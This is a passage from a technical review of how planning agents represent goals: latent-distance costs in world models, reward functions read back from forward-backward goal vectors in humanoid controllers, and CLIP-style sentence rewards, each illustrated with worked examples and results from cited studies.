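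The cause is partly the size of the robot in the picture. In the start and goal frames that Sakib and colleagues inspected, the robot covers about half of the image but accounts for 72 to 79% of the squared distance. Other encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and the raw pixels, also gave too much weight to the hand, except on one task with CLIP, where the two costs were equal.

One experiment tested how this affects behaviour by running every candidate plan in a copy of the simulator, which removed prediction errors. The planner with its released cost solved none of the 72 episodes across six object tasks (12 per task). The same set-up solved 100% of episodes on a drawer-closing task and 96% on a task that only requires the arm to reach a point, so the search worked.

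Then they changed only the target, giving the planner the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode instead of the final goal picture. The planner solved 65 of 72. This figure is an upper bound, because a deployed robot wouldn't have a recording of the task it is about to do. This target works because the arm and the object moved together in the recording, so an arm that copies the recorded poses tends to carry the object along.

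The encoder and the scoring rule stayed the same, so the hand still counted for more than the object in every comparison. The 65 successes are therefore not evidence that the vectors denote "drawer open" or "button pressed". A target that mostly specifies where the hand goes was enough to produce these successes, given a recording of the hand making the right movements.

### How far from the goal the order holds

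The hand's weight does not explain failures in mazes, where only the agent moves. For mazes, Sakib and colleagues measured how well costs rank frames at different distances from the goal. They built a graph of recorded frames, linking each frame to the next one in its recording and to nearly identical frames from other recordings. They defined distance as the number of links on the shortest route to the goal. At each distance, they compared two neighbouring frames and checked whether the one closer to the goal had the lower cost.

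| Task | Correct order, one link from the goal | Correct order, six links | LeWorldModel's success on distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 200 steps | 0.99 | 0.59 | 13% |
| TwoRoom, 75 steps | 0.99 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Two-joint arm (Reacher), 150 steps | 1.00 | 0.56 | 60% |
| Pushing a block (Push-T), 150 steps | 0.91 | 0.74 | 5% |
| Moving a cube, 150 steps | 0.99 | 0.77 | 19% |

On the maze and in TwoRoom, the order is nearly perfect next to the goal and close to chance a few links away. Sakib and colleagues repeated the test in those two worlds with six kinds of image representation, measuring links on a graph built from true positions. Accuracy fell below 0.55 for all six between five and ten links away. One of the six was raw pixels, with no trained network, so a different training objective probably won't fix this. Training for ten rounds instead of one raised accuracy at six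 links only from 0.55 to 0.57.

They also ran a check without a graph, testing whether a step forward in time within one recording lowered the cost more than a step back. In the medium maze, the forward step had the lower cost 98% of the time when the goal was three blocks of actions away, but only 32% of the time when it was ten blocks away, where the cost more often favored the step back.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the same kind of reversal in TwoRoom by comparing 7,140 pairs of positions. For positions less than 20 units apart, the average distance between their vectors was 15.9. It rose to 20.0 for positions 60 to 80 units apart and 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150. The agent can therefore score the dot as closer to the goal after it has moved farther away. Of the 37 failures on goals 100 steps away, 26 ended with the dot farther from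 the goal than when it started.

Errors in the predictor don't explain this. Singh ran the model forward on real recordings, and 75 steps ahead its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The planner looks only 25 steps ahead. All of these results come from one very simple environment and four trained models, with one random seed for each.

Singh doesn't explain why the distance levels off near 20, but LeWorldModel's training objective may be part of the reason. Like LeJEPA's, it pushes the vectors towards a standard normal distribution, here in 192 dimensions. The squared distance between two independent draws from that distribution averages 2 × 192 = 384, which gives a distance of about 19.6, and nearly all pairs lie within two or three units of that. So once two scenes are different enough to count as unrelated, their vectors are about 20 apart, however far apart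 the scenes are in the world.

This arithmetic doesn't explain the later fall. You et al. propose that the vectors lie near a curved surface that bends back on itself, so two states can be far apart along the surface but close together in a straight line through the larger space.

### Information that the score ignores

An encoder can still capture where things are when the cost is flat. Singh trained a probe, a small model that predicts a known quantity from a vector, to recover the dot's position. It did so with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect, even though straight-line distances between the same vectors could not order the positions. Sakib and colleagues found a similar result on Meta-World. A linear read-out of the image features located the object with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success tolerance, although the cost gave the object's location too little weight.

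Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, prove that the two properties can come apart completely. Squared distance is a sum over the independent directions in which the vectors vary:

‖z − z_g‖² = Σⱼ (cⱼ − c_gⱼ)²

where cⱼ is the vector's coordinate along direction j. If the coordinate has variance λⱼ across scenes, two randomly chosen scenes differ along it by 2λⱼ in squared distance, on average. Hu and colleagues call this the direction's metric leverage. A direction with a tiny variance adds almost nothing to the cost, but a probe can still read it perfectly by multiplying it by a large number.

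Suppose the mug encoder output (0.1m, 3a), where m is the mug's position and a is the arm's. A probe would recover the mug's position exactly by multiplying the first number by 10. But a mug one unit out of place would add only 0.01 to the cost, while an arm one unit out of place would add 9. The proof generalises this by showing that a linear probe can recover the state exactly from an encoding whose distances have an arbitrarily small correlation with distances between states.

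A probe may find the object's position in a goal vector even if the planner doesn't use it. Only testing the cost function can show whether the position affects how the planner scores states.

Hu and colleagues also measured how well the two orders agree in practice, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On Push-T, where a small round agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose, the correlation between latent distance and distance in the task's own quantities was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for DINO-WM, a planner that uses DINOv2 features. Probes nevertheless recovered most of the state accurately from both.

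### Why two studies of Push-T seem to disagree

A figure of 0.13 suggests that the block hardly affects the cost, yet a later study reports that the block dominates it. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, is mostly about altered goal images, but it opens with one-factor tests on 4,000 Push-T scenes. Moving the block by one pixel shifted LeWorldModel's vector by 0.82 on average, and moving the agent by one pixel shifted it by 0.28. When they copied only the block's pose from one scene into another, the vector moved by 99% of the mean squared distance between the two scenes. Copying only the agent's position gave 44%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because distances level off.)

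Sakib and colleagues found that on the same task, LeWorldModel's cost correctly ranks pairs of states by the block's true progress only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Saturation explains most of the conflict. Bhosikar and colleagues found that the latent distance grows quickly as the block moves and then flattens, reaching 59% of the distance between unrelated scenes at 16 pixels and 88% at 32. Blocks in two randomly chosen scenes are usually much farther apart than that, so most pairs lie on the flat part, where the order is mostly noise. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the closest 0.1% of pairs and 0.41 for the closest 5%, but 0.11 for the remaining 95%, which lowers the overall figure.

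The 54% varies with distance in the same way. Sakib and colleagues found the correct order 80% of the time close to the goal, 50% at middle distances and 53% far away.

The two studies also measure different things. A one-factor test measures how much the cost changes when only the block moves. The ordering test uses recorded states, in which the agent moves all the time and the block moves only when the agent pushes it. If the agent moves 16 pixels between two frames to get behind the block, and the block moves 2, then at the average rates the agent's movement shifts the vector by about 4.5 and the block's by about 1.6. The agent accounts for most of the change even though the block's movement has three times the effect per pixel.

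Sakib and colleagues blame their low figure on the moving agent, which they think dominates the changes in the image. The swap test makes it doubtful that this is the main cause on Push-T, and saturation better explains why the order is good near the goal and poor elsewhere. Their claim about the hand on Meta-World has firmer support, because there they moved the hand and the object separately. But that claim concerns a different encoder and a robot that fills half the picture, whereas the Push-T agent is a small disc.

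So near a Push-T goal, the states that score best do have the block close to its target. How good the match is depends on what the person wants. According to Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, the benchmark counts a run as a success if

√(agent error² + block error²) < 20 and the block's angle is within 20° of the target

with errors in units of which there are about 2.3 to a pixel. Take a state in which only the block is off, by 5 pixels, and another in which only the agent is off, by 15. If the effects grow in proportion over such short distances, both shift the vector by about 4.1 or 4.2, so the planner ranks them as nearly equal. The benchmark passes the state with the misplaced block, at 11 units, and fails the state with the misplaced agent, at 34. Someone who cares only about the block would call the state with the misplaced agent perfect. Benchmark success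 and the intended set are different things, and here the planner's cost lies somewhere between them.

No fixed formula of the vector's 192 numbers would describe the set of states the agent scores as reaching the goal. Bhosikar and colleagues needed 52 directions to capture 90% of the vector's response to moving the block. The response also changes direction as the block moves. After a shift of 2 to 4 pixels, the vector still moves in nearly the direction a tiny shift would predict, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more, but at 32 pixels the similarity is 0.28. Someone who learned which combination of numbers stands for "block to the left" in one scene would have to learn it again after moving the block.

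### Repairs to the cost

Several groups have replaced or retrained the cost function, nearly always to raise success rates. These changes don't necessarily help a person tell which states the agent will accept as reaching the goal.

Singh's simplest repair scores candidates by the distance between decoded positions. A linear probe W turns each vector into a position, and the scored set becomes

{ s : ‖W f(s) − W z_g‖ ≤ ε }

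which is a disc around the goal, blurred by the probe's average error of 1.7 units. A person can read this before the agent moves, as with the marked goals of Vélez García and colleagues, but somebody has to supply labelled examples of the quantities to decode.

Singh also trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two frames of the same recording and used the estimate as the cost. It needs no labels. Singh then compared pairs of positions at equal straight-line distance, some within one room and some on opposite sides of the dividing wall:

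| Cost | Cost across the wall, relative to the same room | Success, Singh's copy of the model | Success, original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.96 | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated number of steps | 1.24 | 98% | 34% |

Each success rate comes from 50 goals 100 steps away. The estimated number of steps is the only one of these costs that is higher when a wall is in the way. It gave the best result on Singh's copy, although it predicts straight-line distance less accurately than the probe does.

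On the original weights, the learned cost did much worse than the probe. The network had learned from encoded camera frames, but the planner applies it to predicted vectors, and the original model's predictions are less accurate. The 34% result is from after Singh retrained the network on predicted vectors as well.

A step-counting cost is meant to score a state as reaching the goal when few steps remain to the goal picture. The states it actually scores that way depend on what the network learned, so a person would have to run the one-factor test again to find them. Even the intended set depends on where the arm is, because the goal picture shows the arm and the arm needs time to get there. Sakib and colleagues tried an existing temporal-distance cost on the six Meta-World object tasks, and it solved none of them, even with exact dynamics. They attribute this to the arm's travel time.

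In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) train a small network to give later frames of a successful run lower costs than earlier ones, without estimating time. They first run a planner from starting points near the goal, where the old cost works, and train the network on the successful runs. Then they move the starting points outwards and repeat. In a world with a wall and a doorway, success rose from 54% to 98%.

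They also reported how the order changed, which most work in this area leaves out. On 16 cases in which the wall and doorway had moved since training, the new cost ordered 85.8% of pairs the same way as the true route length, against 71.9% for the old cost. The new cost still puts about one pair in seven in the wrong order, and only a map of the costs would show which ones.

The distance of You and colleagues, measured along a network of training examples, is easier to inspect. Their cost for a predicted vector q is

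min over i, j of ( ‖q − v_i‖ + D_ij + ‖v_j − z_g‖ )

where v_i and v_j are among the four training vectors nearest to q and to the goal, and D_ij is the length of the shortest path between them through the network. Every training vector comes from a recorded image, so a person could look at the chain of pictures behind a score. On the cube and Push-T tasks, this raised success on the most distant goals by 16 and 15 percentage points.

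When q is close to the goal, however, the formula switches back to straight-line distance. The repair stops distant states from scoring well by accident, but it doesn't change the ranking of the states nearest the goal, so if the old cost gave the hand too much weight there, the new cost does too.

The path can also include changes that no action could produce. When Sakib and colleagues reimplemented this cost function on Push-T, 65.9% of the links in its routes moved the block more than 15 pixels at once without a push. It succeeded on 11% of goals 150 steps away. Their own planner, which penalizes jumps between recordings and aims at frames a few moves ahead, succeeded on 71%.

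### Training the encoder towards what counts as success

Other repairs keep the plain distance and change the vectors. Hu and colleagues add a training term that raises the correlation between latent distances and distances in chosen task quantities, such as the block's position and angle. Success rose by 2.5 to 10.2 points on all five of their tasks. As a control, they trained another model to predict the same quantities from its vectors. Those quantities were easy to decode, but the model's planning improved less consistently, as one would expect from their argument about leverage.

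If the correlation were perfect, a person could describe the scored set in terms of the chosen quantities alone. Hu and colleagues prove that, with exact predictions, M candidates and a correlation of ρ, the chosen candidate's squared error in the task quantities exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2s√(M(1 − ρ)), where s is the standard deviation of that error among the candidates. For 300 candidates and ρ = 0.9, the bound is about 11 standard deviations, which rules out almost nothing. For the bound to be one standard deviation or less, ρ would have to exceed 0.999.

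Hara and Suzuki start from the success criterion. In their cube-stacking task, the hand must end within 2 cm of its goal position, but a linear read-out of LeWorldModel's vector recovers the hand's position with a median error of 3.2 cm. The vector is therefore too coarse to separate all the successes from the near misses. They add a training loss that makes the quantities in the criterion readable, and in one such model the hand's error fell to 0.14 cm.

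Training on the hand's position alone didn't significantly change the robot's success rate. Training on both the hand and the object raised it from 30% to 35%, and training on the criterion's quantities raised it by 3.5 points on Push-T and 3.4 on the cube task. The criterion is easy to state, but Hara and Suzuki discard the read-out after training and plan with the distance between whole vectors, so the set of states the planner scores as reaching the goal is no easier to describe than before. Zeng and colleagues also train on physical quantities, along with several other objectives. On the cube task, the share of qualifying comparisons in which the latent order contradicted the physical order fell from 45.5% to 32.8%.

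### When a readable score still fails

Even an explicit score doesn't ensure that the agent reaches the goal. On 16 Meta-World tasks, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replaced the predictor with the real simulator and scored each plan's outcome by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target instead of the latent distance. With plans five steps long, success was 92% when the target was five steps ahead and 41% when it was twenty steps ahead.

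Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that a planner can get stuck in this way with perfect predictions and a perfect search. In their example the state moves along the curve (s, s²), and the goal is at s = 2. The squared distance to the goal is

D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

Only s = 2 has D = 0, so the states scored as reaching the goal are exactly what a person would want. The agent still fails because D is 15.3 at its current state, s = −1.5, and would rise to 18 at s = −1. Each plan can raise s by at most 0.625, and every state the agent can reach that way has a larger D, so the best-scoring plan is to stay where it is.

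Their remedy is to find a recording that leads from a similar start to a similar end and aim at a frame near its beginning. With LeWorldModel's weights and the search unchanged, this raised average success across four tasks from 9.2% to 59.8%. An operator who logs these intermediate frames can see where the planner was aiming at each moment, but learns nothing new from them about the final goal vector, whose scored set is the same as before.

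## Goal vectors that stand for reward functions

A goal picture shows a single scene, so it can't express goals like walking forwards continuously or reaching a shelf without crossing a laptop. A reward function can express these goals because it gives every state a number, which may be negative. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, showed how to turn any reward function into a goal vector using a forward-backward representation. Their encoding is an average that can be reversed with a few lines of algebra, so anyone who has the encoder and its training states can compute a reward for every state from the vector.

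### Predicting where the agent will spend its time

The method starts from a prediction that involves no reward. Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and then follows a policy π. The successor measure is the expected time it will spend in each state s′ from then on, with later time counting for less:

M^π(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s′ | s, a, π)

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that is certain to arrive at s′ after two steps and stay there has M = 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. Multiplying the time in each state by the reward there, and adding up, gives the value of the action:

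Q(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′

Once M is known, this sum evaluates the policy under any new reward.

A full table of M would need an entry for every pair of states, for every action and every policy. Touati and Ollivier compress it with two networks. The backward network B turns a state into d numbers, and the forward network F turns a state, an action and a goal vector z into another d numbers. (B originally took the action as an input too, but many later versions use only the state.) Training makes the product of the two approximate the successor measure:

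M^π_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data at s′. Each vector z has a policy π_z, which picks the action with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz.

Putting the approximation into the sum for Q gives F(s, a, z)ᵀ multiplied by Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′). That second factor doesn't depend on the current state, the action or the policy. It is an average over the training states, and it becomes the goal vector:

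z = E[r(s) B(s)]

With this choice, F(s, a, z)ᵀz is the action-value function of π_z under r. Since π_z always takes the action that maximises its own action-value function, it is optimal for r.

Training uses no rewards. The algorithm draws a random z, takes a recorded step from one state to the next, and adjusts F and B until the visits predicted from the first state match the current visit plus γ times the visits predicted from the second. Touati and Ollivier prove that perfect training yields an optimal policy for every bounded reward. In a finite world, an exact solution exists if the vectors have as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. In practice they have far fewer, and about 100 were enough to navigate the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* from its screen.

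Goal vectors can also be added and subtracted. The vector for reaching a state g is B(g), the vector for reaching the nearer of two states is B(g₁) + B(g₂), and the vector for reaching g while avoiding h is B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets how bad h is. The agents solved the avoidance task in two mazes, with a simulated robot arm, and in *Ms. Pac-Man*, although they had no training on forbidden states.

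### Reading the reward back

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that B produces, r(s) = B(s)ᵀw. Encoding it gives z = E[B(s)B(s)ᵀ]w. Writing C for the matrix E[B(s)B(s)ᵀ], this is z = Cw, so w = C⁻¹z and

r_z(s) = B(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ z

C depends on the encoder and the training states but not on the goal, so a person needs to compute it only once.

Most rewards are not weighted sums of this kind. For those, the formula returns the projection of r onto the rewards that B can express, which is the weighted sum closest to r in average squared error over the training states. This is because the best-fitting weights are C⁻¹E[r(s)B(s)], which is C⁻¹z. Touati and Ollivier prove that π_z is optimal for this projection if F is fully trained for a given B and the data cover every state. The read-back reward therefore describes the agent's goal, which may differ from the reward the person wrote.

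Suppose a mug can be at four positions along a shelf, each equally common in the training data. If B is (1, 0) for positions 1 and 2 and (0, 1) for positions 3 and 4, then C has ½ on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so multiplying a vector by C⁻¹ doubles each component.

| Reward at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 | Goal vector z | Reward read back |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | (0.25, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 3, −2, 0, 0 | (0.25, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
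| 1, −1, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | (0.75, 0.5) | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 |

Asking for position 1 produces a vector that denotes positions 1 and 2 equally, and asking for position 1 while forbidding position 2 produces the same vector. In general, two rewards r and r′ have the same vector exactly when E[(r(s) − r′(s))B(s)] = 0, that is, when their difference is uncorrelated with every component of B. The reward in the third row is uncorrelated with B, so the agent treats it as no goal.

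The last row adds 1 to the reward everywhere, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged. An operator who compared the vectors (0.25, 0) and (0.75, 0.5) in a log might think that someone had changed the goal. Comparing the read-back rewards would show that the goal is the same, because they differ by exactly 1 at every position.

Touati and Ollivier saw this kind of merging in a grid of four rooms. With 25 numbers per vector, the agent often stopped right next to its goal instead of on it, and a map of its values was blurrier than with 75. They expect short vectors to keep the broad layout of a reward and lose local detail, because training favours patterns that change slowly as the agent moves.

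They also prove that the loss from using the projection is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between r and the read-back reward. In the first row that gap is 0.5, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of up to 10. Staying at position 1 forever earns 10, so the bound gives no guarantee here.

A goal vector can be misleading even when every state has a different encoding. Suppose B outputs a single number, the position itself, so no two positions collide and the vector for "reach position 3" is 3. C is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/4 = 7.5, so the reward reads back as 0.4 times the position, which is highest at position 4. A fully trained agent would push the mug past its target to the end of the shelf. Searching for collisions would not reveal this error, but applying the inverse formula does.

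A better B can avoid this with only two numbers. Touati and Ollivier give the example of positions on a ring, encoded as the cosine and sine of their angle. The vector for any target then decodes to a reward that peaks at the target, falls off smoothly on both sides, and leads the agent there by the shortest route.

The formula is also one possible guess at what the person wanted. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, shows that r_z is the average of all rewards that share the vector z, assuming that rewards are random and independent across states. If people only ever ask for single positions, that assumption is wrong, and the best guess from the vector 3 is position 3. So the most likely intention behind a vector depends on what people tend to ask for, even though the agent's objective does not.

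The individual numbers in z have no fixed meaning because the latent space can be rotated, but rotation doesn't change the read-back reward. If an invertible matrix A turns B into AB, then z becomes Az and C becomes ACAᵀ, and the A's cancel in the formula. A person could therefore use the read-back reward to compare goals given to two separately trained agents.

The read-back reward alone still doesn't determine where the agent will end up, because rewards accumulate over time. Suppose the agent is in a state with reward 0.5, and a state with reward 1 is ten steps away, with no reward on the way. With γ = 0.9, staying put has a discounted return of 5, while walking to the better state and remaining there has a return of 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 3.5, so the agent stays where it is.

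### States missing from the data

Both z and C are averages over the training states, so a state missing from the training data contributes to neither. Training also does not constrain B at that state. The formula still returns a number for it because B is a network that accepts any input.

Suppose the shelf has a fifth position that appears in no recording, and B happens to output (2, 0) for it. The vector (0.25, 0) then gives position 5 a reward of 1, twice the reward of the position the person asked for. Touati and Ollivier note that their theorem makes sense only if the training data cover every state the agent can reach. Someone reading a vector back should therefore check how close each high-scoring state is to the recorded ones.

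Thin data also harm the features at states that do appear. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, explain that training on successor measures involves actions that nobody recorded, whose results the networks must estimate. They instead train the features to predict the next encoded state, which uses only recorded actions. This objective alone made the vectors of different states increasingly similar, which narrowed the range of rewards that the features could express. Adding a penalty that keeps the numbers in the vector uncorrelated prevented this, and the method worked on data where earlier ones did poorly.

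### When the policy departs from the reward

The proof that π_z pursues r_z assumes a fully trained F. The policy picks actions with F, not with the inverse formula, and Ollivier points out that the two agree only if F is trained perfectly. Ollivier's results suggest training each policy directly on the readable reward, B(s)ᵀC⁻¹z.

Training can fall short of the exact solution even in a tiny environment. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, trained a forward-backward representation in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate every correct answer. After 100,000 training steps, its predictions of future visits still had an error of about 0.04, and its policies differed from the optimal ones. They attribute this to a circularity, since F defines the policy and the policy determines what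 F should predict. Their analysis shows that the standard proof of convergence doesn't apply, but not that training must fail.

They also prove that if the vectors have fewer numbers than there are state-action pairs, the predicted values can be wrong by any amount for some rewards. On the shelf, for example, a reward of 1,000 at position 1 and −1,000 at position 2 has the vector (0, 0), so the agent predicts a value of 0 for every action, however large the two rewards are.

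Their remedy avoids this circularity by predicting future visits only for the policy that produced the data. The error in the three-state world then fell below one millionth. The agent improves on the recorded behaviour only once, so it may fall short of the best policy for the reward its vector denotes. The simpler method scored higher than the original on eight of ten groups of benchmark tasks, though often by less than the variation between runs. The largest gain was for a simulated four-legged robot, from 246 to 645 points.

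*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), which systematically tested agents on new rewards without further training, had found the original method, forward-backward representations, "best across the board". In the same comparison, for which Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach reimplemented six existing methods from scratch, forward-backward representations did best of the six in only two of the ten groups. With one cube to move and named quantities as input, they succeeded 2% of the time, while a method that learns distances between states succeeded 30% of the time.

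### Features chosen without a list of tasks

Ollivier's more basic criticism is that forward-backward features "have no reason to be optimal" for any particular set of tasks. They are trained to predict where many policies will lead, which may not produce the best features for the tasks people will request. Someone who knows the likely tasks should instead choose the features that perform best on them on average. Ollivier shows how to do this for several assumptions about rewards, including random rewards at every state and rewards at a few scattered goals.

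But in the same paper, Ollivier shows that the best features for random rewards can be uselessly narrow. If the agent can reach any state and stay there, has a discount factor close to 1 and may use only one feature, the best feature is zero everywhere except at two states. The agent checks the reward at those two states and goes to the better one. Assuming that nearby states have similar rewards changes which two states these are, but there are still only two.

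The inverse formula would make such a vector very easy to read, as a positive reward at one state and a negative reward at the other, but the vector would have lost nearly everything the person asked for. Forward-backward features, by contrast, have to describe long-term movement through the whole environment. Ollivier compares them to a world model and suggests that mixing several assumptions about rewards might improve them, but leaves open how much.

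### Humanoids that take rewards, poses and motions

The largest agents built this way control human-like bodies. Researchers call them behavioural foundation models because they train once without task rewards and can then pursue new goals with no further training. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used a method called FB-CPR to train one such agent, Meta Motivo, to control a simulated body with 23 movable parts. About 29 hours of recorded human motion guided the training.

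People can set the model's goal with a reward, a target pose or a recorded movement, each of which becomes a vector in the same space. The table compares the model and a larger 288-million-parameter version to the best agents trained separately for each task.

| Prompt | Goal vector | Meta Motivo, base | Meta Motivo, larger | Trained for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (45 tasks) | average of r(s)B(s) over sampled states | 61% of the specialist's score | 72% of the specialist's score | 100% by definition |
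| Goal pose (50 poses) | B(pose) | 48% reached | 66% reached | 98% reached |
| Motion (990 unseen clips) | average of B over frames | 83% tracked | 84% tracked | 94% tracked |

The inverse formula does not give this model's whole objective. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that short vectors leave forward-backward training with little guidance about which behaviours to learn, and that it tends to collapse onto a few poor ones. They therefore added a second network, which judges whether a state looks as though it came from a human recording that matches the vector. The policy maximises

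F(s, a, z)ᵀz + αQ(s, a, z)

where Q is the expected future score from that network and α sets its weight. The formula recovers only the reward behind the first term. A vector that reads back as "raise the left hand" will produce whatever way of raising it balances that reward against resemblance to the recordings. Without the first term the model scored worse on both rewards and motion tracking, so the reward part of the vector does affect behaviour.

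Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the behaviour against what people expect. Fifty people watched clips of Meta Motivo and of specialist agents trained separately for each task, covering all 45 rewards and 50 poses. The viewers judged whether each agent had done the task and which one moved more naturally. On the reward tasks, they found the two about equally successful, although the specialists had collected far more reward. They rated Meta Motivo as more human-like in 83% of the reward tasks and the specialist in 4%. On the pose tasks, they preferred Meta Motivo's movements in 69% of cases, even though the specialists reached the poses more often.

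Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute the preference to underspecified rewards. A person who writes a reward for moving forwards usually also wants the body to move like a person's, and the recordings supply the human-like movement. The study compares the reached set with the intended set, but its ratings don't show whether the read-back reward matches either. A direct test would rank a large library of body poses by r_z, show the top ones to people who know the prompt, and compare them with the poses the agent adopts. The researchers have released the model and code, so others could run this test.

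The range of goals is also narrow. The model's inputs describe only the body it controls, so it cannot handle tasks that involve objects or navigating a room. No vector in its latent space stands for "mug on the shelf", because no input to B contains a mug.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the approach to a real Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints, after training in simulation with randomised masses, friction and sensor noise. They kept the three kinds of prompt and added a term to the policy's objective that penalises unsafe movements, such as pushing a joint to its limit. In simulation, a version with full information and fixed physics scored an average of 299 points on the reward tasks. The deployable version, which receives only the robot's sensor measurements, scored 222 with randomised physics and 207 in a different simulator.

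B takes 463 numbers about the body, some of which the physical robot's sensors do not measure, so the read-back reward is easiest to compute on simulated states. Averaging a whole movement into a single vector discards the order of the frames. For tracking, Li and colleagues instead give the policy a new vector at every step, made from the next few frames, so someone would need the whole sequence of vectors to recover the movement.

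The vector given to the robot may also no longer be the direct encoding of a request. If the robot performs a pose badly, Li and colleagues start from B(pose) and use the cross-entropy method to search for nearby vectors that do better in simulation, without changing the networks. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) also argues for adding a way to search among the policies that a forward-backward model already contains. The inverse formula works on the new vector too, so the rewards recovered from the two vectors can be compared. If the new vector's recovered reward corresponds to a different pose, but the vector makes the robot adopt the requested one, then the recovered reward is a poor guide to that robot's behaviour.

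## Goals given as sentences

A person who wants the mug on the shelf and the lamp on can write exactly that. The sentence leaves out the agent's arm, which a goal picture would include, and anyone can read it to check the goal. But many agents use only the sentence's vector, which they compare with their camera images.

The encoder usually comes from an image-text model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image network and a text network that output vectors of the same length. It learns from batches of captioned images to place each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions in the batch. The text network splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each. It uses the vector at the end of the sentence to represent the whole sentence.

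The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(s, l) = f(s) · g(l) / (‖f(s)‖ ‖g(l)‖)

Here f(s) is the vector of the camera image in state s, and g(l) is the vector of the sentence l. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this kind of score as an agent's only reward. A simulated humanoid learned to kneel from the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", without a hand-written reward function for kneeling.

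### Scores that depend on other sentences

The same cosine similarity can mean different things in different models. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted similarities into probabilities that an object is in the picture. A 50% probability corresponded to a similarity of 0.22 for CLIP models and 0.05 for SigLIP 2, a newer model. CLIP is trained only to match an image to its own caption better than to the other captions in the batch. SigLIP's training treats each image-caption pair separately, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI*.

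Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, scored each image against several sentences at once. For a goal l and a list of candidate goals that includes l, they computed a softmax:

p = exp(sim(s, l)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(s, l′)/τ), summed over all candidates l′

The agent received a reward of 1 if p exceeded a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity affect p. The set of rewarded states depends on the whole list of sentences, because p depends on all of them.

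| Similarity to the goal sentence | Similarity to rival sentences | p | Counts as success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.73 | yes |
| 0.28 | 0.27 and 0.28 | 0.42 | no |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.95 | yes |

The first two rows use the same image, goal sentence and encoders. The second row adds a sentence to the list, and the image no longer counts as a success because it would now need a similarity to the goal just above 0.283. In the third row, an image that barely matches the goal counts as a success because it matches the only other sentence on the list even less.

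Baumli and colleagues drew the rival sentences at random from the agent's other tasks and kept them fixed during training, so that the reward for an image would not vary by chance. A run with a different draw would reward a different set of images for the same sentence. Their agents worked in a simulated house and on an emulated Android phone. As the agents earned more computed reward, they also earned more true reward. The gap between the two stayed steady, but longer training can teach an agent to exploit such a gap.

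The wording of the goal also mattered. For opening phone apps, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe scenes and are rarely instructions. For this kind of score, a description of the finished state makes a better goal than an instruction.

Rocamonde and colleagues dealt with the scale problem by adding one baseline sentence, which describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Their reward is

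R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(v) + (1 − α)v − g‖²

where v, g and b are the vectors of the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, each scaled to length 1, and proj(v) is the point closest to v on the line through b and g. With α = 0, the formula reduces to cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line counts.

For example, let b be (1, 0, 0) and g be (0.8, 0.6, 0), and let the third coordinate reflect the lighting. A kneeling robot in unusual light has the vector (0.64, 0.48, 0.6), and a standing robot in normal light has (1, 0, 0). Both have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the goal. With α = 1, the kneeling robot scores 0.998 and the standing robot still scores 0.8.

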